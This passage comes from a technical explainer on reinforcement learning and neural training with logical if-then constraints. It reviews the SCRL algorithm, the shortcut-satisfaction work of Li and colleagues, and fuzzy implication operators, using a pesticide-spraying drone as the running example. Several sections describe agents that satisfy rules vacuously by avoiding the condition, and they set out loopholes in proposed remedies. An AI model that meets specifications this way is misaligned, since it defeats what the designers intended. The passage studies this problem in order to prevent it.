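The drawback is again the number of combinations. Pal and Li can build a hull for each rule separately, which keeps the program small but can include forbidden corners when several rules interact. Building one hull for all the rules together excludes those corners, but requires a copy of the variables for every combination.

Integer programming can thus avoid solving many of the combinations, but it needs an explicit model. If the drone's state were reduced to 2,500 grid cells and ten speeds, with five actions, the program would have 125,000 occupancy variables and would need the transition probabilities for each. Zhang and colleagues reject the approach because it needs this model and because the search scales poorly to large problems. A reinforcement-learning agent needs only a simulator to fly in, so a designer without a model has to choose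 among the alternatives by training.

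## If-then requirements and satisfaction by avoiding the condition

In the spraying rule, the condition P is that field 2 receives more than 300 units, and the consequence Q is that field 3 receives at least 800. The rule can be written as "not P, or Q", so it holds for three of the four combinations of P and Q. In two of these, P is false, and the rule holds no matter how much field 3 receives. An agent can therefore satisfy the rule by keeping P false, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

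### The cheaper way to comply

The table compares two ways for the trial policy to comply, assuming each unit takes one step of hovering and each step reduces the reward by 0.1.

| | Delivered to fields 2 and 3 | Violations | Penalty (minimum) | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial policy | 450 and 500 | 150 and 300 | 150 | |
| Make P false | 300 and 500 | 0 and 300 | 0 | +15 |
| Make Q true | 450 and 800 | 150 and 0 | 0 | −30 |

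Making P false and making Q true both remove the penalty, but making P false gives 45 points more reward. Dividing each violation by its threshold makes Q the smaller change, which may influence what the agent tries first, but a well-trained agent still ends up avoiding P. It also gains nothing by continuing to deliver 500 units to field 3, since the rule no longer applies and each unit delivered reduces the reward.

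This matters more in a medical task that Zhang and colleagues also set, in which a simulated supplier serves five regions of a district in Beijing. If the two low-demand regions together receive more than 800 units, the three high-demand regions must together receive at least 1,200. For one group of agents, the only constraint in training was to keep the low-demand regions at or below 800. Their average violation of the full rule over ten runs was 0.0, but that score can't show whether the high-demand regions received 1,200 units or none.

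### When avoidance is acceptable

Whether avoidance is a fault depends on why the designer wrote the rule. The rule "If the motor is above 90 degrees, the fan must be on" is meant to prevent damage, and an agent that keeps the motor cool also prevents it. The farmer may want extra pesticide on field 3 because heavy spraying of field 2 drives insects there, in which case spraying field 2 less also solves the problem.

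But suppose field 2 has an infestation that takes 450 units to clear, and the farmer wants the drone to treat field 3 at the same time. A drone that stops at 300 units leaves the infestation in place and field 3 untreated, with no penalty. The farmer has left out the requirement that field 2 receive at least 450 units. Adding it rules out stopping at 300 units and leaves an ordinary "and" (at least 450 units for field 2 and treatment for field 3), which multipliers can handle. This works if the farmer knows that field 2 will need the treatment. If infestations come and go, a fixed minimum wastes pesticide whenever the field is healthy.

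### The rotated-digit experiment

An experiment in image classification shows the problem clearly. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the labels from every 6 in a set of handwritten digits and instead gave the network the rule that if an image rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, the original is a 6. The network could satisfy this rule by learning to recognise sixes or by classifying the rotated images as something other than 9.

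The first column of the table gives accuracy in percent, and the other three give percentages of the sixes.

| Method | Accuracy | Rule holds | Rotated image not classified as 9 | Image classified as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8 | 98.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

DL2, which multiplies the violations in an "or", raised compliance from 27 to 91 percent but recognised no sixes, and neither did the other existing methods in the comparison. The 98.8 percent figure must cover all ten digits, because a network that recognises no sixes still scores 89.4 percent. On sixes, the unlabelled class, the new method scored 97.7 percent. On digits from a different collection, it scored 80.2 percent overall, compared with 69.9 percent for DL2 and 82.1 percent for a network trained with every label.

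The slopes of DL2's product help explain its failure. No labelled image is a 6, so ordinary training pushes the network's confidence in that answer towards zero. Suppose the network gives "6" a confidence of 0.01 for the original image and "9" a confidence of 0.6 for the rotated one. The violations are 0.99 for "the image is a 6" and 0.6 for "the rotated image is not a 9". The slope for each part equals the other part's violation, so the loss pushes "9" down with a slope of 0.99 and "6" up with a slope of 0.6. As the confidence in "9" falls, the push towards "6" weakens, and it disappears once P is false.

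### Weights that change during training

Li and colleagues' remedy gives each part of a formula its own weight. It works as follows:

1. The weights of the parts start equal, are never negative and always add up to 1.
2. The cost of the formula is the weighted sum of the violations.
3. The network takes a step that lowers the cost.
4. The weights take a step too. In an "or" they move to lower the cost, which shifts weight to the smallest violation. In an "and" they move to raise it, which shifts weight to the largest.

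Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. In an "and" of "or"s, each bracket and each alternative inside it has a weight, and the method multiplies each alternative's weight by its bracket's weight.

For the trial policy, the "or" starts with a penalty of 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 300 = 225, and a unit of progress in either field lowers it by 0.5. If the weights move to 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is 180. At 1 and 0, it is 150, the ordinary minimum. Li and colleagues' first theorem shows that this holds more generally. Once the weights have converged, each bracket's penalty is the minimum within it, the overall penalty is the largest of these minimums, and it is zero exactly when the formula holds. The method therefore changes how training proceeds but still ends with the usual max-min penalty.

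The early pushes can keep a learner from getting stuck on an impossible alternative. Li and colleagues give the example "v² ≤ −1, or 3v ≥ 2", whose first alternative no real number satisfies. At v = 0 the violations are 1 and 2. Taking the minimum selects the first, whose slope there is zero, so v doesn't change. With equal weights, the second alternative pushes v up until it reaches 2/3 and the formula holds. However, the first violation remains smaller until v passes about 0.30, and until then the weights shift towards the impossible alternative. If they shift too fast, the learner still gets stuck.

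These weights do not favour Q over "not P". In the digit task, the labelled nines probably pushed the network towards Q. A rotated 6 looks like a 9, so not classifying it as one conflicts with the labels, whereas recognising sixes does not. Even so, the share of rotated sixes that the network did not classify as nines rose from 27 to 50 percent. The spraying task has no labels, and its reward favours avoiding the condition.

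The method also sets the penalty's strength automatically, roughly by dividing each squared cost by twice the current average cost. This keeps the average slope near 1 as the violations shrink, until the average cost reaches a floor of 0.01. With an ordinary quadratic penalty, the slope would shrink along with the violations. The comparison with DL2 changed both the weights and the strength, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

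### Stricter formulas should cost more

One formula entails another if every case that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, "field 3 receives at least 800 units" entails the whole spraying rule. Li and colleagues' second theorem states that α entails β exactly when the converged cost of α is at least the cost of β in every state. For the trial policy, the stricter requirement has a cost of 300 and the rule has a cost of 150, which fits the theorem. With DL2 the costs are 300 and 45,000, so the rule has the higher cost even though it is easier to meet. The theorem's ordering is useful because training often stops before the cost reaches zero.

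The theorem holds when each quantity has limits on only one side. Reversing signs where necessary makes every limit a ceiling. If α has a penalty of t, lowering every quantity by t makes α hold. Since α entails β, β then holds too, so β's original penalty was at most t. Conversely, if β's penalty never exceeds α's, then whenever α holds, both penalties are zero and β holds too.

The theorem can fail when the same variable has both upper and lower limits. For example, "(v ≤ 0 or v ≥ 3) and v ≥ 1" entails "v ≥ 3", but at v = 1 the penalty is 1 for the first formula and 2 for the second. The spraying rule sets only an upper limit on field 2 and a lower limit on field 3, so the theorem applies to it. But "field 2 receives at most 300 units" entails the rule, so the ordering does not protect against avoidance.

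### Which side a fuzzy operator pushes on

Fuzzy logic has several operators for "if P then Q", and they differ in whether they raise Q or lower P. Van Krieken and colleagues compare them on the rule "if something is a raven, it is black". Let a be the network's confidence that an object is a raven and c its confidence that the object is black. The last two columns show how strongly each operator raises c and lowers a.

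| Operator | Truth of the rule | a = 0.6, c = 0.3 | a = 0.1, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.1 and 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 1.67 and 0.83 | 10 and 0 |

The last column describes an object that is almost certainly neither a raven nor black. The Gödel and Goguen operators still push its "black" score up. Van Krieken and colleagues argue that lowering the "raven" score is usually the right correction, because most objects are not ravens.

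An experiment supports this, using a digit classifier and a different set of rules, about when two images show the same digit. With the Reichenbach operator, accuracy rose from 95.2 to 96.5 percent, although only 8 percent of the total push was on Q. The pushes on P were in the right direction 99 percent of the time. The Gödel operator pushed only on Q, in the right direction 11 percent of the time, and accuracy ended at 95.0 percent. The Reichenbach rules also had ten times the weight of the others, which may explain part of the difference.

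He, Dai and Li found in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) that the same push against the condition can make a network less accurate. They trained a network on coloured shapes, with labels for the shapes and the single rule "if it is blue, it is a circle". The network could already identify the colours, but after training with the Reichenbach operator it no longer classified anything as blue. Most samples were neither blue nor circular, and each of these added a small push against "blue".

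One remedy gives less weight to samples with a low loss, which include those where the condition P is unlikely. One version squares each loss, and another ignores losses below a threshold. In a task with photographs arranged as addition problems and one label per class, accuracy rose from 19 to 86 percent. In a second task, with 100 classes in 20 groups, the best version reached 23.6 percent, compared with 23.0 without any rules. The rules in the second task only linked each class to its group, so they gave little information about which class was correct.

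The two findings are compatible. Lowering P is right for the many samples where P is false, but the network needs enough labels to keep recognising the samples where P is true.

### An agent can change the condition itself

A classifier that avoids P wrongly predicts that P is false for a fixed image, and this error can be found with a labelled test set. A drone that delivers only 300 units to field 2 actually makes P false, so there is no error to find. Learned weights don't solve this, because the penalty is zero whether the drone avoids P or achieves Q.

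Choosing another fuzzy operator doesn't prevent avoidance either. The Gödel operator raises Q if the training algorithm follows its gradient, but every operator in the table gives a score of 1 when P is completely false. An agent that receives only the score as its reward can therefore still earn full reward by avoiding P. Reporting "not P" and Q separately, as Li and colleagues did for classifiers, is still useful here. Equal starting weights may also help an agent that would otherwise work only on whichever of the two is closer to being satisfied.

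### Three remedies and their loopholes

The remedies below apply to rules about single runs. In Zhang and colleagues' version, P concerns a policy's average delivery, so P is true or false for the whole policy, and the designer can just report both fields' deliveries.

One remedy is to take P out of the agent's control. The simulator can start a random selection of runs with 450 units already on field 2, so that only Q can satisfy the rule. The drone must then learn to supply field 3. However, it may learn to do so only in those runs and still keep field 2 under 300 in the others. The simulator could instead draw infestations at random and require Q whenever field 2 is infested. The penalty calculation must then use the simulator's record to determine whether P holds. If it uses the drone's camera, the drone can avoid the requirement by not flying over the infested area.

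Another remedy is to score Q only on runs where P held. For example, the designer may allow Q to fail in at most 5 percent of those runs. This is an ordinary limit on an average cost. A run's cost is 0.95 if P holds and Q fails, −0.05 if both hold, and 0 if P is false, and the average must not exceed zero. This limit leaves two loopholes. Suppose P holds in 100 of 1,000 runs and Q fails in 40 of those 100. The drone can avoid P in those 40 runs, which lowers the failure rate to zero without giving field 3 any more pesticide. Or it can overspray field 2 in 700 more runs where field 3 already gets its 800 units. P then holds in 800 runs, and the 40 failures are exactly 5 percent of them.

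The designer should also report how often P occurred and compare that with how often it occurred for an agent trained without the rule. If P held in 100 runs before training with the rule and in 3 afterwards, the agent has probably learned to avoid P. Three runs are weak evidence about Q, since a policy that violates Q 60 percent of the time when P holds would satisfy it in all three about 6 percent of the time.

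Reporting how often P occurs doesn't give the agent anything to exploit, because the frequency doesn't enter its reward. But if the designer requires P to occur in, say, 10 percent of runs, the drone can meet the quota by delivering 301 units to field 2 on days when that field is healthy and field 3 is easy to supply.

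## Choosing among alternatives at random during training

Training a separate agent for each alternative can take many runs. Training on the minimum takes only one, but the agent may spend that run pursuing an alternative it can never meet. Zhang and colleagues designed an algorithm called Situational-Constrained Reinforcement Learning (SCRL) to try to avoid this problem while training a single agent on the whole rule. When SCRL calculates a penalty, it picks one of the alternatives at random and penalises the agent for violating that one.

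### From deliveries to a penalty for each step

SCRL repeats one cycle throughout training. The drone flies a batch of runs with its current policy, and the program uses them to estimate how much each field receives on average. The program then calculates how far each atomic constraint is from being satisfied, adjusts that constraint's multiplier, subtracts a penalty from the reward of every recorded step, and improves the policy using the new rewards.

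Every atomic constraint has the form

a₁ρ₁ + a₂ρ₂ + … + a₅ρ₅ ≤ b,

where ρᵢ is the expected density of field i, and the designer chooses b and the numbers aᵢ. The violation degree is the left side minus the right side. The two constraints in the spraying rule are ρ₂ ≤ 300 and −ρ₃ ≤ −800, and the trial policy's violation degrees are 150 and 300.

Each constraint has its own multiplier, which Zhang and colleagues call the penalty factor κ. It starts at 0 and follows the usual multiplier update. With a step size β of 0.01, the trial policy raises κ to 1.5 for field 2's constraint and to 3 for field 3's.

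The program also has to decide which steps to penalise. It does this with a state weight w, which measures how much spraying in state s adds to the violation:

w(s) = (sum of aᵢ over the fields that the drone is spraying in state s) / (|a₁| + … + |a₅|).

For field 2's constraint, w is 1 over field 2 and 0 elsewhere. For field 3's constraint, w is −1 over field 3 and 0 elsewhere, because time spent there reduces the violation. The penalty for a step is κ × w. If both constraints had to hold, the trial policy would receive a penalty of 1.5 for each step over field 2 and a bonus of 3 for each step over field 3.

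A constraint can also compare two fields. If field 1 must receive no more than field 4, w is 1/2 over field 1 and −1/2 over field 4. When several requirements must all hold, SCRL adds their penalties.

### An alternative that cannot be met

Zhang and colleagues first consider penalising only the least violated alternative in an "or", then explain how this can fail. Suppose the drone's route forces it to deliver at least 301 units to field 2, and it currently delivers 301 there and 795 to field 3. The violations are 1 and 5, so the penalty applies only to field 2's alternative, whose violation the drone can't reduce. Delivering five more units to field 3 would satisfy the rule, but the first few wouldn't lower the penalty. The violations therefore stay at 1 and 5, and the penalty never switches to field 3's alternative.

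Letting the multipliers accumulate doesn't help, because field 2's factor remains the smaller one however long training lasts. With β = 0.1, it is 0.1 after one round and 1 after ten, while the other factor is 0.5 and then 5.

### The random draw

SCRL calculates the penalty for an "or" as follows:

1. If any alternative has κ = 0, the penalty is 0.
2. Otherwise, the program draws one alternative at random. The probability of drawing alternative j is proportional to 1/κⱼ.
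3. The penalty is κⱼ × wⱼ(s) for the alternative it drew.

For example, factors of 2 and 6 give 1/κ values of 1/2 and 1/6, so the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule to favor alternatives closer to satisfaction while still occasionally exploring the others.

"Closer" describes the whole training history, because κ is a running total. An alternative that the agent violated badly for a long time can have a large κ even if the agent now violates it only slightly.

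Drawing the alternative at random gets the drone out of the trap. After two rounds with β = 0.1, the factors are 0.2 for field 2 and 1 for field 3. The program draws field 3's alternative with probability 1/6, so the drone receives an average bonus of about 0.17 for a step over field 3. Hovering there reduces the reward by at most 0.1 per step, so delivering the missing units now increases the drone's total reward.

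### The same average push on every alternative

An alternative's influence depends on how often SCRL draws it and on the size of its penalty, which also differs between alternatives. The calculation below follows from the paper's formulas but does not appear in the paper. It assumes that the program makes a new draw for every recorded step, as the published pseudocode suggests.

The average weight on alternative j is its probability times its factor:

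pⱼ × κⱼ = (1/κⱼ) / (1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + …) × κⱼ = 1 / (1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + …).

The factor κⱼ cancels, so the result is the same value, H, for every alternative. With factors of 2 and 6, the probabilities of drawing the alternatives are 0.75 and 0.25, and H = 0.75 × 2 = 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. SCRL draws the nearer alternative more often but does not push harder on it on average.

The table compares the average change in reward per step under three methods, with κ = 2 for field 2's alternative and κ = 6 for field 3's.

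| Method | Step over field 2 | Step over field 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multipliers, both constraints required | −2 | +6 |
| Penalise only the alternative with the smaller κ | −2 | 0 |
| SCRL, on average | −1.5 | +1.5 |

On average, then, SCRL trains the agent as if it had to meet every alternative, with one shared multiplier H. H is always smaller than the smallest κ but at least as large as the smallest κ divided by the number of alternatives. The constraint works as an "or" because when any one κ goes to zero, H does too, and the pressure to meet any of the alternatives disappears.

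This suggests a simpler explanation of why the method escapes the trap. As long as every κ is positive, SCRL keeps pushing on all the alternatives, so training can't focus only on an impossible one. Subtracting H × (w₁ + w₂ + …) at every step would do this without randomness, with the same average and no noise. Zhang and colleagues did not test this version, so their experiments don't show whether the random draws contribute anything beyond the average.

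The equal push also makes the direction of training independent of units. Dividing each of the trial policy's violations by its threshold switches the minimum from field 2 to field 3. Under SCRL, this division only lowers the chance of drawing field 2's alternative after the first update from two thirds to 43 percent, and the average pushes on the two fields stay equal.

The drawback appears when the alternatives push the policy in opposite directions. Suppose the rule is "field 2 receives at most 300 units, or at least 800". The two alternatives give field 2 weights of 1 and −1, so the average penalty is H − H = 0 whatever the two factors are. A policy that delivers 500 units gets a noisy signal that, on average, doesn't push it towards either limit, whereas the minimum would push it down towards 300.

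Drawing one alternative for a whole round of training would avoid this cancellation. The agent would have a clear direction within each round, although that direction could change from one round to the next. How often the program draws is therefore part of the method.

### Noise, and what happens near zero

Random draws make the reward noisy. At a step over field 3, the drone gets a bonus of 6 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing from the rule, so the average bonus is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 2.6. At a step over field 2, it gets a penalty of 2 with probability 0.75, so the average penalty is also 1.5, but the standard deviation is only 0.9. In general, when only one alternative has a nonzero weight at a step and that weight is 1 or −1, the variance is H(κⱼ − H), so the more distant alternatives are noisier.

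Much of this noise averages out over a run. Over 800 steps above field 3, the bonuses add up to 1,200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 73. If the program drew only once per run, the total would be 4,800 in a quarter of the runs and 0 in the rest, for a standard deviation of nearly 2,100.

Suppose the drone cuts field 2's delivery to 250 units and leaves field 3's at 500. With β = 0.01, the slack in field 2's constraint lowers its factor by 0.5 per round until it reaches zero, while the violation of field 3's constraint raises its factor by 3 per round.

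| Updates so far | κ, field 2 | κ, field 3 | Chance of drawing field 3 | Average push H | Standard deviation of a step over field 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 25% | 1.50 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 9 | 14% | 1.29 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 8% | 0.92 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 15 | 3% | 0.48 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 18 | no draw | 0 | 0 |

The average push shrinks gradually, so returning a penalty of zero when one κ is zero doesn't create a jump. But the noise shrinks more slowly than the push. After three updates, the drone gets a bonus of 15 on about one in 31 steps over field 3 and no bonus on the rest.

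The rule already holds in every row of the table, but SCRL keeps penalising the drone until field 2's factor reaches zero. That factor falls only when the drone delivers more than the required 300 units to field 2. If it delivered exactly 300, field 2's factor would stay at 2 while field 3's kept growing, and H would rise towards 2. The drone would then earn an average bonus of nearly 2 per step for supplying field 3, which the rule no longer requires. An agent trained this way may end up meeting both alternatives and spraying more than necessary.

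Once field 2's factor reaches zero, the pressure to supply field 3 disappears completely, so the method offers no protection against vacuous satisfaction.

### A rule with several clauses

SCRL takes as its input an "and" of two-way "or"s. Zhang and colleagues' "priority" task for the farm is the equal-split rule from earlier, under which two crops must receive equal amounts if fields 1, 3 and 4 cannot all receive 300 units. An equal split is not an atomic constraint, since it needs one inequality in each direction. In the published formula, the amounts for fields 1 and 4 together must equal the amount for field 3, which gives

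- E₁: ρ₁ + ρ₄ ≤ ρ₃
- E₂: ρ₁ + ρ₄ ≥ ρ₃.

With A₁, A₃ and A₄ again standing for the three minimums, the rule becomes six clauses that must all hold:

(A₁ or E₁) and (A₁ or E₂) and (A₃ or E₁) and (A₃ or E₂) and (A₄ or E₁) and (A₄ or E₂).

The verbal description in the same appendix groups the fields differently, with field 4 on one side and fields 1 and 3 on the other. This would change E₁ and E₂ but not the conversion.

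SCRL makes a separate draw for each clause and adds up the six penalties. It is not obvious that this works, because SCRL may draw the minimum in one clause and the equal split in the next. Suppose all three fields are below 300, and fields 1 and 4 together have always received more than field 3. Then E₂ has held from the start, so its factor is still 0 and the three clauses that contain it add nothing. Suppose also that the three minimums have equal factors, so the remaining clauses all have the same average push H.

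Over field 1, A₁ gives the drone an average bonus of H. But E₁ has a weight of 1/3 and appears in three clauses, so it adds a penalty of 3 × H/3 = H, which cancels the bonus. The same happens over field 4. Over field 3, A₃ and E₁ each give a bonus of H, for a total of 2H. The drone therefore learns to spray field 3 more, which brings it closer to both the third minimum and the equal split. Training toward several alternatives together is an advantage when one change helps all of them.

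In the published results, SCRL's agent satisfied the alternative that an agent trained without constraints was further from satisfying. The unconstrained agent missed the minimums by 22.9 and the equal split by 6.9, while SCRL's agent missed the minimums by 0.0 and the equal split by 15.7. The same happened in the medical version of the task, where the unconstrained agent missed the minimums by 125.1 and the equal split by 7.0, and SCRL's agent missed the minimums by 0.0 and the equal split by 24.8.

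### The two test settings and the competing methods

The experiments use the farm and the simulated district of Beijing, with three tasks in each. The if-then task uses the spraying rule on the farm and the similar rule about low-demand and high-demand regions in Beijing. In the medical priority task, regions 2, 4 and 5 must receive at least 1,000, 200 and 800 units respectively. If that is impossible, the low-demand and high-demand regions must receive equal totals. The joint tasks require both the minimums and the equal split, with lower minimums in the medical version.

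Zhang and colleagues compared SCRL with four other methods. One, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), ignores the constraints. Another, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), subtracts the product of a cost and an adjusted multiplier from the reward. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) developed it to replace hand-tuned penalty weights. A third, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), is a more recent multiplier method.

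The fourth method comes from the original crop-spraying study, *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Chen and Fan, 2021). It puts limits directly on the density of each state, meaning how much time a policy spends there. The algorithm, DCRL, keeps one multiplier for each state's upper limit and another for its lower limit. It subtracts the upper-limit multiplier from the reward and adds the lower-limit one, trains the policy, measures the new densities and updates the multipliers. In the study's version of the farm, every field had a lower and an upper limit on its pesticide, and all the limits had to hold.

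DCRL cannot express an "or", so Zhang and colleagues used it to train the separate agents described earlier, one on each side of every if-then rule. On the spraying rule, DCRL1 must meet field 2's alternative and DCRL2 must meet field 3's. On the priority tasks, DCRL1 must meet the minimums and DCRL2 must achieve the equal split. The joint tasks have no "if", so they need only one version.

### Results

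The first table gives the average violation over ten runs, with standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues describe their thresholds as proportional to the units delivered, so a violation of 5 may not equal five units.

| Task | DDPG | RCPO | CAL | DCRL1 | DCRL2 | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, if-then | 4.84 ± 0.28 | 5.07 ± 0.33 | 16.84 ± 13.13 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 10.15 ± 9.17 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
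| Medical, priority | 30.16 ± 10.61 | 33.36 ± 0.75 | 13.31 ± 7.37 | 32.15 ± 4.44 | 7.95 ± 14.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Medical, joint | 54.04 ± 0.23 | 54.04 ± 0.22 | 36.18 ± 0.4 | 41.03 ± 7.9 | – | 37.17 ± 8.85 |
| Farm, if-then | 4.85 ± 0.17 | 11.49 ± 1.55 | 6.71 ± 3.95 | 3.52 ± 4.76 | 4.69 ± 4.93 | 0.01 ± 0.03 |
| Farm, priority | 10.37 ± 0.3 | 1.26 ± 0.67 | 7.64 ± 2.35 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3.88 ± 4.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
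| Farm, joint | 19.54 ± 0.15 | 13.22 ± 0.92 | 18.61 ± 1.23 | 20.3 ± 10.66 | – | 4.31 ± 2.38 |

The second table gives the average reward, where values closer to zero are better.

| Task | DDPG | RCPO | CAL | DCRL1 | DCRL2 | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, if-then | −2.1 | −2.1 | −4.1 | −14.7 | −11.7 | −13.1 |
| Medical, priority | −2.7 | −2.1 | −4.7 | −3.4 | −29.8 | −18.5 |
| Medical, joint | −2.1 | −2.1 | −5.0 | −30.0 | – | −9.6 |
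| Farm, if-then | −2.1 | −3.2 | −3.8 | −13.7 | −19.2 | −45.4 |
| Farm, priority | −2.1 | −3.2 | −3.7 | −31.3 | −15.2 | −9.5 |
| Farm, joint | −2.1 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −24.0 | – | −24.5 |

SCRL is the only method with almost no violation on all four tasks that contain an "or". DCRL1's violation is equally low on two of them, the medical if-then task and the farm's priority task. The two methods also earn similar rewards on the medical task, but SCRL's reward is much better on the farm task.

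On the spraying rule, SCRL complied but earned a reward of only −45.4. Since no step reduces the reward by more than 0.1, the drone must have flown slowly for at least 454 steps. DCRL1 averaged −13.7, and some of its runs probably complied, so a compliant policy with a much higher reward seems to exist. SCRL would produce this result if it keeps rewarding the drone for supplying field 3 after field 2's alternative holds, but the averages don't show how the agents complied, and poor training could also explain the result.

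The joint tasks don't test random selection, because their rules contain no "or" and so offer no alternatives to choose from. In the medical task, CAL had a violation of 36.18 and SCRL 37.17. The difference is far smaller than SCRL's standard deviation, and CAL also earned the better reward. Zhang and colleagues note that satisfying all the joint requirements may be impossible in some cases. In the farming task, SCRL clearly had the lowest violation, at 4.31. DCRL did poorly there, possibly because its limits apply to individual states or regions and so provide no natural way to compare totals between fields.

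The comparison with RCPO and CAL is less fair than it looks. Zhang and colleagues trained both methods on substitute costs because, they say, neither method supports density constraints directly. But an atomic density constraint is also an ordinary cost limit. If each step over field 2 costs 1, limiting the average total to 300 is the same as requiring ρ₂ ≤ 300. Zhang and colleagues use this equivalence in their convergence proof.

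Qin and colleagues made the conversion when they tested RCPO on their farm. RCPO and DCRL kept within two other sets of density limits about equally well, although DCRL finished sooner. The substitute costs may therefore explain why RCPO broke the spraying rule by 11.49, more than the agent with no constraint. Even with exact costs, RCPO would need a separate run for each side of the rule.

On the task with four alternatives, SCRL earned more than either of the separately trained agents that complied. The other three methods all broke the rule, with violations of 8.6 for the unconstrained agent, 10 for CAL and 10.8 for RCPO. Zhang and colleagues report no standard deviations for these results, so it is unclear how much they vary between runs. More alternatives also weaken SCRL's average push. If four alternatives all have κ = 2, H is 0.5, compared with 1 for two alternatives, so the factors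 have to grow further before they outweigh the reward.

### Random selection compared with the minimum

To test the draw itself, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the minimum and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

| Setting | Selection | Violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Minimum | 0.7 ± 2.3 | −16.0 ± 12.0 |
| Medical | Random | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −18.5 ± 13.2 |
| Farm | Minimum | 0.3 ± 0.8 | −13.6 ± 8.2 |
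| Farm | Random | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −9.5 ± 1.2 |

This comparison almost certainly concerns the priority tasks, although the caption labels them as situational tasks, the paper's name for the if-then tasks. The rows for random selection match SCRL's rewards on the priority tasks (−18.52 ± 13.17 and −9.46 ± 1.20), not its rewards on the if-then tasks (−13.12 and −45.37). So there is no published test of random selection against the minimum on the spraying rule.

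The difference is also small. If these figures come from ten runs, like the main results, a single run must account for nearly all of the medical violation, because the standard deviation is about three times the average and violations can't be negative. For example, one run with a violation of 7.3 and nine with 0 would give 0.7 ± 2.3. One failure in ten runs is weak evidence against using the minimum. If exactly one of the twenty medical runs was going to fail regardless of the training method, it had an even chance of being one of the ten trained with the minimum.

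The paper defines the minimum as the smallest penalty κ × w in the current state, not the smallest κ or the smallest violation. With factors of 2 and 6, the penalties over field 2 are 2 and 0, so the minimum is 0. Over field 3 they are 0 and −6, so the minimum is −6. Using this minimum never discourages the drone from spraying field 2 and always gives it the full bonus for spraying field 3, even when field 2's alternative is nearer. If the program follows this definition, the experiment did not test the problem that motivated the random draw. A direct test would include an alternative known to be impossible and compare random selection with choosing the smallest violation.

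### What the convergence proof covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that their penalty leads to a compliant policy, given a small enough step size, but only for a single atomic constraint. They treat the constraint as a limit on total cost, where the cost of each step is the sum of aᵢ over the fields the drone is spraying. The violation degree then equals the average total cost minus b. The penalty κ × w equals κ/d times the step's cost, where d is |a₁| + … + |a₅|, so κ/d is an ordinary Lagrange multiplier with step size β/d. The proof then relies on Tessler and colleagues' convergence result for such multipliers.

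That result has its own conditions. The step sizes must shrink over time at suitable rates, with the multiplier changing ever more slowly relative to the policy, so a small constant β is not enough. Every local minimum of the cost must also satisfy the limit, meaning that if no small change to the policy can reduce the cost, the policy must already comply. Without this second condition, Tessler and colleagues explain, the algorithm may settle on a policy that breaks the limit, and the penalty acts only as a bias towards lower costs.

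An "or" can easily break this condition. In the trap, the policy that delivers 301 and 795 units is a local minimum of min(violation 1, violation 2) but doesn't comply. Random selection avoids that failure, but the equal average push creates another, as the earlier example with two fields and three policies shows.

Policies A and B obey the rule there and earn 4 each, while policy C breaks it and earns 6. With a new draw at every step, SCRL's average penalty is H for each unit delivered to either field. All three policies deliver 10 units in total, so A and B are worth 4 − 10H each and C is worth 6 − 10H. C is worth 2 more however large H is, so an agent that chooses policies by their average reward never obeys the rule. Convergence for rules with an "or" therefore can't be proved in general for this version of the algorithm, even with a smaller step size.

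## Requirements about time: always, eventually and until

The spraying rule concerns total deliveries, so the order in which the drone visits the fields doesn't matter. Suppose the farmer also wants field 2 to receive no more than 300 units until field 3 has received its 800. A drone that gives field 2 more than 300 units before turning to field 3 breaks the new rule, even if its final totals match those of a drone that sprays field 3 first. To penalise this, the designer needs a score for the whole flight.

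### Minima and maxima over time

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Its formulas compare measured quantities with thresholds, join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and add operators for time. "Always" means that a requirement must hold at every time step, so it is an "and" over time steps and its margin is the minimum over them. "Eventually" means that the requirement must hold at at least one time step, so it is an "or" and its margin is the maximum. The resulting margin for a whole trajectory is called the robustness of the formula.

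"A until B" combines the two by requiring B to hold at some step and A to hold at every step before it. Each step's value is the smaller of B's margin at that step and A's lowest margin before it, and the robustness is the largest of these values. The table applies this to a flight with four checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to field 2 so far | 0 | 200 | 250 | 450 |
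| Delivered to field 3 so far | 0 | 300 | 850 | 850 |
| Margin of A (field 2 at most 300) | 300 | 100 | 50 | −150 |
| Margin of B (field 3 at least 800) | −800 | −500 | 50 | 50 |
| Lowest earlier margin of A | – | 300 | 100 | 50 |
| Smaller of B's margin and A's lowest earlier margin | −800 | −500 | 50 | 50 |

The largest number in the bottom row is 50, so the flight obeys the rule. "Always A" has a robustness of −150 on the same flight, and "eventually B" has 50.

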